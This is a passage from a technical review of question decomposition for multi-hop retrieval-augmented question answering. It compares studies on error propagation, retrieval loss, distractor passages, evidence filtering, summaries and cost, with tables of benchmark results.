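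*When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (Wei, Lawrie and colleagues, 2022) examines 50 wrong answers from models that answered HotpotQA sub-questions in turn without training on the dataset. The error came from an earlier step in 40% of cases and from the last step in 18%. In the other 42%, the reference answer was faulty or incomplete. Excluding those cases, about two thirds of the errors began before the last step. For example, one question asked whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands. The passage describes Deerhunter only as an American rock band, but the model accepted it as a Christian one, and the final answer was wrong.

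### Which step goes wrong

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on the 2,417 MuSiQue development questions. In one test, the models received all the paragraphs, including the distractors, and the correct sub-questions, so bad sub-questions can't explain the errors. They had to answer each sub-question and name the paragraph that supports the answer, all in one reply. The table shows the percentage of questions in some of the categories.

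| Model | Everything right | Sub-answer and its paragraph both wrong | Only sub-answers wrong | Intermediate sub-answer wrong, final answer right | Only the final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 18.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 | 30.2 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.3 | 23.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

For eight of the nine models, the most common error was a wrong sub-answer with the wrong paragraph. Distractors would produce errors like this, but Liu and colleagues did not run the test without distractors, so some of these errors may have other causes. Others may be differences in wording. GPT-5 scored 0.853 F1 for naming the right paragraphs but only 0.468 for its sub-answers.

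Errors almost never occurred in the final step alone. Models sometimes reached the correct final answer despite wrong sub-answers, but they still had every paragraph in the prompt at that step. A model given only the sub-answers would have less information for correcting such errors.

In another test, the models had to write the sub-questions themselves. On four-hop questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 92% of the reference steps, while Llama-3.1-70B produced only 59%. Poor decomposition therefore seems to be a problem mainly for weaker models and longer questions. *PRISM* attributes only 8% of its system's errors to it.

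Leaving out a sub-question appears to do more harm than adding one. On 2WikiMultihopQA, *From Query to Logic* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.41 when its system wrote one sub-question fewer than the reference, 0.48 when the numbers matched, and 0.69 when it wrote one more. Each score comes from a different set of questions, though, so the extra sub-question may not have caused the higher score.

Liu and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-70B answer the correct sub-questions in separate calls, each with all the paragraphs. They sampled ten answers per call and combined them by probability. For comparison, the model wrote ten chain-of-thought replies to the whole question, and the most common answer counted. The F1 scores were:

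| Hops | Chain of thought | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 71.7 | 74.2 |
| Three | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| Four | 57.7 | 49.9 |

Separate calls did better on short chains and much worse on four-hop questions, which fits the break-even calculation. The prompt also instructed the model to treat earlier answers as given, even if the paragraphs supported different answers. A system that lets later steps correct earlier ones might lose less accuracy.

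### Lost in retrieval

A search can fail even when the first sub-answer is right. If a later sub-question refers to that answer with a phrase such as "this place", the search query lacks the name it needs. Zhu and colleagues, who built ChainRAG, call this failure "lost in retrieval".

One MuSiQue question asks which region of S-Fone's country contains John Phan's birthplace. S-Fone is a Vietnamese mobile operator. A system that did not rewrite its sub-questions found the correct birthplace, Da Nang. Its next sub-question was in which region of S-Fone "this place" is located. The system retrieved a passage about the company and answered Ho Chi Minh City, where S-Fone was founded. ChainRAG included "Da Nang, Vietnam" in the query, retrieved the right passage, and answered South Central Coast.

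The table shows what percentage of the needed passages appeared in the top two search results.

| Dataset | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Second, rewritten with the missing name |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 55.5 | 40.9 | 58.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 57.5 | 49.9 | 54.3 |
| HotpotQA | 54.7 | 49.2 | 61.8 |

Better retrieval also improved the answers. When the final step received only sub-answers, turning off the rewriting lowered F1 on MuSiQue from 50.5 to 38.2. On 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 fell only from 62.6 to 59.7, because many of those questions split into two independent parts. Without rewriting, decomposition can be worse than a single search. It lowered GLM-4-Plus's F1 on MuSiQue from 37.9 to 30.3, but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 29.8 to 37.5.

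*Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* reports that rewriting restored the missing name in 79.3% of cases. The system in that paper avoids the rewrite by writing such sub-questions one at a time. Both methods depend on the earlier sub-answer being right. If that answer is wrongly given as the Maple Leaf Arena, a clearer query makes the search more likely to find the wrong passage.

### Locking on to a distractor

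*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated searching on 1,186 chemistry questions. Each question requires one to four facts, drawn from research papers, the chemical database PubChem and Wikipedia. Eleven models could each search up to five times. After each search, the model wrote a partial answer and used it to choose the next query. This works much like writing one sub-question at a time, except that the final call also receives retrieved passages.

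Sometimes the searches locked on to a similar but wrong subject, such as benzylic compounds when the question required phenoxyl ones. Astaraki and colleagues call this a distractor latch. On questions the models could not answer from memory, average accuracy was 84.8% in runs without a latch and 30.9% in runs with one. The share of questions affected ranged from 11.1% for GPT-5 to 24.2% for Mistral Large.

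The comparison is observational, so it doesn't show that latches caused the whole 53.9-point gap. Hard questions are probably more likely both to produce a latch and to fail for other reasons. Even if latches caused the whole gap, preventing every one would raise accuracy by only about 6 points at GPT-5's latch rate and 13 at Mistral Large's. Chemistry has many compounds with similar names, so latches may be less common in questions answered from Wikipedia.

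Changing direction between queries can also be useful. In 47.2% of cases, GPT-4o's second query included none of the key terms from its first partial answer. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as the model abandoning a weak first guess. Requiring every query to repeat the previous answer could prevent such corrections.

Despite this latching, repeated searching was more accurate on average than supplying all the gold passages at once (80.9% against 69.1%). Part of the gain came from written reasoning. GPT-4o scored 56.3% with the gold passages, 78.1% when told to reason step by step over them, and 82.0% with repeated searches. Repeated searches corrected many of Mistral Large's errors, but it gained only 2.7 points because it also gave wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly from the gold passages, about 11% of the total.

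Astaraki and colleagues also report that 87.3% of wrong answers came from runs in which the search had found the correct information. This chemistry figure covers any wrong answer for which the right entity appeared in the retrieved text, so it can include wrong choices at earlier steps. It therefore need not conflict with the finding by Liu and colleagues that the final step is rarely the only problem.

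### Details lost along the way

The arena question depends on the word "home", which a sub-question can lose as easily as a short sub-answer can. If the first sub-question becomes "Which arena did the Maineiacs play in?", both arenas are correct answers.

The system in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* retrieves single sentences, such as one saying that "he" won the Academy Award for Best Actor at a ceremony in 1990. Without the rest of the passage, the model can't tell that "he" is Daniel Day-Lewis. Adding the passage's subject to the front of each sentence raised exact match by 9.2 points on MuSiQue, 9.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 5.2 on HotpotQA, with the same sentences retrieved. A short sub-answer can lose its context in the same way, though this experiment tested retrieved evidence, not sub-answers.

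*Hi-Q* checks whether each pair of sub-questions preserves every condition in the original question. The check led to repairs in 15% to 19% of splits, but it raised F1 on MuSiQue only slightly, from 56.5 to 57.2. On four-hop questions, it added one point.

Splitting a question that is already specific can also make retrieval worse. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that the sub-questions may add noise or draw the search away from what the user asked. In rare cases, none of the sub-questions found better evidence than the original question did.

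### The case against explicit sub-questions

Wei and colleagues argue that a model with enough training data doesn't need explicit sub-questions. They trained BART, T5 and UnifiedQA, three language models much smaller than current ones, on HotpotQA and on DROP, a dataset whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. The sub-questions came from an annotated dataset.

With all the training data, no form of decomposition did significantly better than training on the whole question. Two explicit versions, in which the model inserts each sub-answer into the next sub-question as text, did clearly worse. In these versions, the training signal from the final answer reaches only the last step, so it can't correct errors in the earlier steps. Versions that kept the earlier steps in the prompt scored about the same as direct answering.

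Decomposition helped when training data was scarce. Models that answered sub-questions without any HotpotQA training beat models trained directly on HotpotQA until the directly trained models had seen 100 to 250 examples for UnifiedQA, or 250 to 500 for T5.

The result applies only partly to current systems. Most prompt a model without training it on the task, so the problem with the training signal doesn't arise. Wei and colleagues recommend decomposition when the model can't be trained or when it improves search. They also did not compare contexts with and without distractors. In the Chain-of-Questions experiment, decomposition helped a trained model clearly when distractors were present but gave it no advantage with a clean context, so the two results could both be right.

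Their broader point is that a model can learn to combine facts without writing out sub-questions. This probably applies even more to current models, which have had much more training on multi-step problems. Some newer results support this. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B reached 57.2% exact match on MuSiQue with chain of thought and 55.0% with the correct sub-questions in the prompt. But the second prompt allowed only short answers, so the model couldn't write out its reasoning.

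*Hi-Q* also compared two older decomposition methods with a single search, using GPT-4o-mini on the small collections. Average exact match was 48.2% for the single search, 40.7% for Least-to-Most and 35.7% for Self-Ask. Self-Ask retrieved more of the gold passages than the single search (89.6% against 80.2% in the top five), so missing evidence doesn't explain its lower score. Differences in answer wording explain part of the gap, since it was 12.5 points in exact match but only 4.4 in F1. With Llama-3.3-70B, Self-Ask scored slightly higher than the single search.

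*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tested decomposition in closed-book question answering, where the model receives no passages. Splitting a question does not supply facts the model lacks, though it can help the model decline to answer when it lacks them. Because the test included no passages, it doesn't show whether decomposition reduces errors caused by distractors.

### Calls and tokens

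Direct answering needs one model call. A simple decomposition into n sub-questions needs n + 2 calls: one to split the question, n to answer the sub-questions, and one to give the final answer. Searching, rewriting and checking can add more. If every sub-question call receives all the passages, the model processes them n times.

*Hi-Q* reports the average cost per question:

| System | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
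|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropRAG, no decomposition | 1 | 1,411 | 88 | 23.1 |
| IRCoT, no explicit sub-questions | 2.9 | 43,701 | 74 | 6.4 |
| Self-Ask | 6.4 | 4,591 | 98 | 8.0 |
| Least-to-Most | 5.4 | 6,874 | 424 | 11.0 |
| *Hi-Q*, cheaper version | 2.9 | 4,641 | 131 | 4.8 |
| *Hi-Q*, full version | 5.7 | 12,343 | 558 | 13.5 |

The full version of *Hi-Q* uses almost nine times as many input tokens as PropRAG, but fewer than a third as many as IRCoT. PropRAG's time includes searching its graph of facts but not building it. The lighter version of *Hi-Q*, which writes shorter explanations and splits a question at most once, scored 3.3 points lower in average exact match than the full version.

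Sampling several answers at each step requires more model calls as chains get longer, because each combination of earlier answers needs its own call. In the separate-call test by Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 2.6 calls for two-hop questions and 8.0 for four-hop ones, with ten samples per call. The chain-of-thought method did better on the four-hop questions with a single call of ten samples.

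Reasoning models can write much more text when they search repeatedly. In the chemistry study, GPT-5 wrote 713 tokens per question with the gold passages and 5,593 with repeated searches. But decomposition doesn't always produce more text than direct reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its standard mode wrote 910 tokens when it reasoned over the gold passages and 715 when it searched repeatedly.

### Keeping alternatives and checking answers

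One way to limit error propagation is to keep several candidate sub-answers. Suppose a model names the Colisée in six of ten samples and the Maple Leaf Arena in four. It then answers 3,677 in nine of ten samples about the Colisée, and 4,500 in all ten about the Maple Leaf Arena. The combined probabilities are

$$P(3{,}677)=0.6\times0.9=0.54,\qquad P(4{,}500)=0.4\times1=0.4.$$

The system chooses 3,677. If it sampled only one answer to the first sub-question, it would follow the false chain 40% of the time. But keeping both candidates won't help if the invented passages mislead the model in most samples. Liu and colleagues used this kind of calculation in their separate-call test, which scored 2.5 to 3.3 points higher than chain of thought on two- and three-hop questions but 7.8 points lower on four-hop questions.

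*Hi-Q* tried voting over whole decompositions instead. On MuSiQue's full collection, exact match rose from 37.4% with one decomposition to 38.3% with two and 39.0% with three. Three decompositions cost 2.6 times as much as one.

The samples can also be used to choose which sub-answer to check. Liu and colleagues analysed cases where the final answer was wrong, and in 70% of them the sub-answer with the lowest confidence was the first wrong one. This is a modest result, because with only a few sub-answers, a random guess would also be right fairly often.

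Checking a sub-answer against its passages can stop a model from answering without evidence. *Hi-Q* declined to answer 49 of 50 questions that the researchers had made unanswerable, but it also declined 11 of 100 ordinary questions. Such a check may still miss a false chain, because a passage does say that the Maple Leaf Arena holds 4,500 spectators, even though the question asks about a different arena. The check must also compare each sub-answer with the original question, including the word "home". *Hi-Q*'s check returns only "resolved" or "unresolved", so it can't represent conflicting evidence or several possible bridge entities, as the paper acknowledges.

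A system can also give the model the retrieved text in the final step, so the model can catch a wrong sub-answer. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* tested this with GPT-4o-mini and its own search method. F1 on HotpotQA was 63.4 with the retrieved text and 57.5 with sub-answers alone. On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, the difference was less than a point. In the same paper's rerun of ChainRAG on MuSiQue, ChainRAG scored 51.2 with the retrieved sentences and 44.7 with sub-answers. Zhu and colleagues had found a small advantage for sub-answers with the same model and dataset, so that advantage doesn't seem reliable.

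## Does decomposition do more than filtering, summarising or training?

When a system splits a question into sub-questions and bases its final answer on the short sub-answers, the model works through simpler questions, and the final prompt omits nearly all the passage text. Either change could explain a better score. If removing text is enough, filtering or summarising the passages could improve the score as much, usually with fewer model calls.

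### The four-way comparison

To separate the two changes, researchers would have to test four methods on the same questions and passages:

| | All passages in the final prompt | Short text in the final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question | Direct answering | Direct answering from a summary |
| Sub-questions | Decomposition with the passages kept | Decomposition with sub-answers only |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of removing text, and comparing the rows shows the effect of splitting the question. Suppose direct answering scores 62, a summary raises this to 66, and sub-questions with the passages kept raise it to 65. If the two effects are independent, decomposition with sub-answers only should score about 69. A score of 66 would mean that splitting the question adds nothing once the text is short. Each of the four methods would also need a run without distractors to show whether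 it reduces the drop in score that distractors cause, which makes eight runs in all.

Zarrinkia and colleagues came closest to this design in their study of Graph-RAG, which stores a collection as a graph of entities and their relationships. Each search returned about 10,000 tokens of descriptions, relationships and passages. The model received either all of this or a version that a program had compressed to about 4,000 tokens. The program found names from the question in the graph, followed links from them for up to three steps, and prioritised text about the nearest entities.

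They also varied the prompt. The direct prompt asked only for the answer. The structured prompt told the model to write the question as a query in SPARQL, a language for searching linked facts, and then fill in the unknowns from the text. For the arena question, the query would link the team to an unknown arena, and that arena to an unknown capacity. This is decomposition within a single reply. Averaged over 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy in percent was:

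| Model | Direct, full text | Direct, compressed | Structured, full text | Structured, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.7 | 37.8 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.0 | 57.5 | 61.7 | 60.5 |

With the full text, the structured prompt raised each model's score by 7.7 points, so its benefit can't come from shorter input. Compression helped the small model only with the structured prompt and the large model only with the direct prompt. Perhaps either compression or the structured prompt is enough for the large model to find the relevant facts, so adding the other doesn't help.

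The table doesn't show what happens when the final step receives only sub-answers, because the model always received at least the compressed text as well. The direct prompt also asked for no written reasoning, so some of the 7.7 points may come from reasoning in general. Another part comes from the model answering more often. On MuSiQue, the small model declined 52.0% of questions with the direct prompt and 20.6% with the structured one.

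SPARQL wasn't essential. When Zarrinkia and colleagues asked for ordinary sub-questions instead, the small model averaged 55.1% with the full text, slightly more than with SPARQL and compression together. The large model averaged 58.1%. But Self-Ask, which shows the model worked examples of follow-up questions, scored 8 to 10 points below the direct prompt on HotpotQA, although it raised the large model's MuSiQue accuracy from 35.2% to 46.8%.

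Accuracy depends heavily on how a program shortens the text. Keeping only the first part of the text, up to the same 4,000-token limit, lowered the small model's accuracy with the structured prompt from 70.6% to 42.4% on HotpotQA. Keeping the pieces most similar to the question gave 67.4%, and following the graph gave 76.6%. But on LightRAG, another Graph-RAG system, the graph method lowered the large model's accuracy with the structured prompt by 10 to 17 points.

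### Sub-questions used only for search

Some systems use sub-questions to find passages and then answer the whole question directly. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Ammann, Golde and Akbik tested this with and without a reranker. A model wrote up to five sub-questions, and the system searched with each one and the original question. In every version, the answering model, Qwen2.5-32B, received ten passages and no sub-answers. The F1 scores are for HotpotQA, and the search times come from 250 questions in another dataset, MultiHop-RAG.

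| System | F1 | Search time per question (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 31.3 | 0.03 |
| With sub-questions | 32.3 | 16.7 |
| With a reranker | 32.9 | 0.88 |
| With both | 35.0 | 18.9 |

Reranking alone gained more than decomposition alone and took about a twentieth of the time. Together they gained 3.7 points, more than the 2.6-point sum of their separate gains. Ammann and colleagues explain that sub-questions find more of the evidence but also bring in noise, which the reranker filters out. On MultiHop-RAG, using both raised the share of questions with at least one gold passage in the top ten from 78.1% to 87.2%.

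This only partly tests decomposition, because the sub-questions worked more like extra searches than steps in an argument. The model wrote exactly five sub-questions for 98.6% of HotpotQA questions, although 67.4% of those questions need only two supporting sentences. It also wrote all the sub-questions before searching, so later ones couldn't use earlier answers.

Zhu and colleagues report that ChainRAG with GPT-4o-mini scored 64.6 F1 on HotpotQA when the model answered from retrieved sentences and 60.7 when it answered from sub-answers. Much of the sub-questions' value on that dataset may therefore come from their use in retrieval.

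### Selecting the evidence

In the distractor setting, the gold passages are already in the prompt, so better search can't explain a gain. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in this setting on HotpotQA. F1 was 17.3 to 21.4 points lower when the prompt included all the paragraphs instead of only the sentences labelled as evidence. Some of that loss may come from unneeded sentences in the gold paragraphs, because the evidence-only prompt left those out as well as the distractors.

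Their system selects evidence in two stages. One trained model picks the relevant paragraphs, and another picks sentences from them. A third can write sub-questions to guide the choice of sentences. The answering model then receives the selected text but no sub-answers. With sub-questions, the selectors reached an F1 of 98.2 for paragraphs and 89.6 for sentences. The sub-questions did not affect the paragraph score, because the system writes them only after choosing the paragraphs.

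Barati and colleagues found that decomposition made little difference overall. The largest gains accompanied training the answering model and controlling which sentences it received, and the best system reached 89.0 F1. This is good evidence that filtering can produce most of the gain on HotpotQA. The evidence is weaker for other distractors, because the selectors were trained on more than 90,000 HotpotQA questions and may have learned to recognise that dataset's distractors.

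Filtering and decomposition can also be combined. *PRISM* gives its passage selector the sub-questions and prompts it to keep only passages that directly support the query. The selector can discard a needed passage whose connection to the query is less obvious, such as the one on the Colisée, so another model looks for evidence to add back.

### Summaries and notes on each passage

Summarising the retrieved documents is one way to test whether a model still needs sub-questions once most of the text is removed. Lee and colleagues, who developed NeuRIT, compared ordinary RAG with RankCoT, which condenses the documents into a reasoned summary. The summary raised accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5% on HotpotQA and from 42.3% to 43.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, while a reranker alone lowered both scores slightly. The gains from summarising were modest, and the comparison did not include a decomposition system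 with the same model and documents.

Another option is to keep the passages and have the model assess them in writing. In *Chain-of-Note*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B to write a note on each passage before answering. A note can record that a passage gives the answer, only provides useful context, or is irrelevant. If no passage helps, the model should answer from memory or say "unknown". GPT-4 wrote the notes for 10,000 training questions.

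Yu and colleagues then replaced relevant passages with irrelevant ones, keeping the total number of passages fixed. The table shows average exact match on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which all contain mainly single-hop questions.

| Irrelevant passages | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 67.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| 80% | 54.5 | 57.7 |
| All | 39.7 | 47.7 |

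Notes made the model more accurate in every condition, but they hardly made it more resistant to irrelevant passages as long as at least one relevant passage remained. When the share of irrelevant passages rose from zero to 80%, accuracy fell by 10.4 points without notes and 10.0 with them. When every passage was irrelevant, the total drops were 25.2 and 20.0 points. Notes therefore seem to help mainly when the model should ignore all the passages. These drops don't measure the effect of distractors alone, because each step also removed relevant passages.

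Writing notes also increased the answering time from 0.6 to 12.0 seconds per question. Yu and colleagues avoided this delay by training the model on a mixture of answers with and without notes, then having it answer without them. This model was slightly less accurate than the one that wrote notes, but still more accurate than the ordinary model.

It is unclear how well notes would work on multi-hop questions. A note could keep details that a short sub-answer loses, such as the word "playoff". But the model might dismiss the passage on the Colisée if it writes its note before linking that building to the team.

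### Training with irrelevant passages

Decomposition may need to be combined with training, because a model that splits a question into sub-questions can still be misled by irrelevant text. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested Llama-2-13B in the Self-Ask format, in which the model writes a sub-question, receives a passage from a search, answers, and repeats until it reaches a final answer. When they replaced the search results with random passages, accuracy fell by more than 10 points on average across five datasets, four of them multi-hop.

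They also examined questions the model got right without passages but wrong with them. With low-ranked search results, 68% of the errors on 2WikiMultihopQA were in the answers to sub-questions, whereas with random passages, 60% were in the sub-questions themselves. Irrelevant text can therefore lead the model to write bad sub-questions as well as answer them incorrectly, at least when it writes each sub-question with earlier passages in its context.

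To build training data, Yoran and colleagues had a GPT-3 model decompose questions without any passages, then kept the decompositions that contained the known intermediate answers. They attached the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage to each step, with equal probability. About 500 multi-hop questions were enough to train the model. When tested with random passages, it did about as well as a model trained and tested without passages.

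On average, the model with mixed training beat one trained with only top search results by 0.2 points when both received top results, 0.4 with low-ranked results and 3.2 with random passages. Most of the gain was therefore against random passages, the easiest distractors for a retriever to avoid. None of these tests included a context of only gold passages, so they can be used to check whether irrelevant passages were worse than no passages, but not to measure how much accuracy fell when distractors were added to gold passages. The later fine-tuning with hard distractors also helped most when the prompt contained no useful passage.

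Training and summarising can add to each other. Lee and colleagues applied RankCoT summaries to three models that other researchers had trained to cope with noisy passages. RetRobust is a model from Yoran and colleagues, InstructRAG learned to explain how the answer follows from the documents, and PA-RAG learned to give robust answers with good citations. Accuracy in percent was:

| Model | HotpotQA, passages | HotpotQA, summary | 2WikiMultihopQA, passages | 2WikiMultihopQA, summary |
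|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetRobust | 40.8 | 43.8 | 35.2 | 39.9 |
| InstructRAG | 45.3 | 51.7 | 44.6 | 50.1 |
| PA-RAG | 49.3 | 53.9 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

RetRobust's low scores are weak evidence about its training method, because this version uses the older Llama-2-13B and was trained only on the single-hop Natural Questions dataset. Comparisons within each row are more reliable, and they show gains of 3.0 to 6.4 points from the summaries.

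### Checking passages and abstaining

Yoran and colleagues also tried a filter that doesn't require training the answering model. A small natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, checked each sub-question and its answer against the retrieved text. If any pair failed the check, the system discarded the passages and used an answer generated without them. This prevented passages from lowering accuracy but lost some of their benefit on 2WikiMultihopQA. In about half of the mistaken rejections the researchers examined, the answer did follow from the text.

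For the arena question, a good check would reject "Maple Leaf Arena" as the answer to where the team played its *home* games. The system would then answer from memory, even though the gold passages were available, and might give 4,250, as a model did in the *DRAGIN* example.

Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, distinguish two problems that call for different responses: missing evidence, and evidence that appears alongside conflicting, negated or otherwise misleading text. A small classifier, the Sieve, looks for misleading text and stops the process if it finds any. Otherwise an 8-billion-parameter language model, the Sage, either answers or reports that the evidence is missing.

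On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 from an earlier model trained to abstain. However, the main accuracy score counts abstention as correct whenever the prompt contains misleading text, even though a passage with the right answer is also there. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the system can find the answer among distractors.

In a more direct follow-up test, Won and colleagues took each set of five passages that the Sieve had flagged, removed each passage in turn, and ran the classifier again to find a clean set. Accuracy on the flagged questions rose from 24.7% to 86.7% on a version of Natural Questions and from 38.0% to 94.3% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. The samples were small, at 113 and 71 questions.

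The misleading documents in these tests were mostly artificial, and none of the eight test sets is a standard multi-hop benchmark. When two invented passages form a false chain, removing one still leaves the other. A filter could remove both, but on multi-hop questions it must do so without removing a gold passage.

### Reasoning models

Current reasoning models write long reasoning before they answer, and they probably often split questions without being told to. None of these studies measured how often they do this or compared that reasoning with explicit decomposition on the same passages, so the available evidence is indirect.

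Larger models seem to need the sub-question prompt less. In the tests by Zarrinkia and colleagues, the prompt for ordinary sub-questions raised average accuracy by 14.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.1 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Neither is a reasoning model. In the chemistry study by Astaraki and colleagues, GPT-4o gained far more from step-by-step reasoning than from adding repeated searches to it. A prompt that merely asks for sub-questions will probably add little for a model that already reasons at length.

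Reasoning doesn't reliably protect against distractors. In NoisyBench, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points on MuSiQue when given hard negatives, so any splitting of the questions it did on its own was not enough to prevent the loss. Answering sub-questions in separate calls could still help such a model by keeping unrelated passages out of later prompts. Researchers could test this by giving a reasoning model the same passages in one call or in several, with the same total limit on generated text.

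### Matching the remedy to the distractor

No study compared all these remedies on the same distractors, so the following matches combine test results with inference from how each method works.

| Situation | Remedy that fits best | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | A relevance filter, or training on mixed passages | Yoran and colleagues gained most on random text |
| Related passages without a rival answer | Selecting paragraphs and sentences | Barati and colleagues found large gains on HotpotQA |
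| Rival answers about other entities | Sub-questions that name the bridge entity | Chain-of-Questions had a smaller drop |
| A passage that contradicts the evidence | Detecting the conflict, then removing the passage or abstaining | Won and colleagues tested this mainly on artificial conflicts |
| A false chain | Checking each sub-answer against the original question and the passages | Inference only |
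| No useful passage | Searching again, answering from memory or abstaining | Notes and training both helped most here |

False chains are the hardest distractors for a filter to catch because each invented passage looks relevant to one step. With decomposition, the system may catch the error at the first sub-answer, but if its check misses the error, it can become permanent. When a later step fails, the system in *State-Centric Decision Process* rewrites the remaining sub-questions but keeps the findings it has already approved. A wrongly approved answer, such as the Maple Leaf Arena, therefore stays in place through every new attempt.
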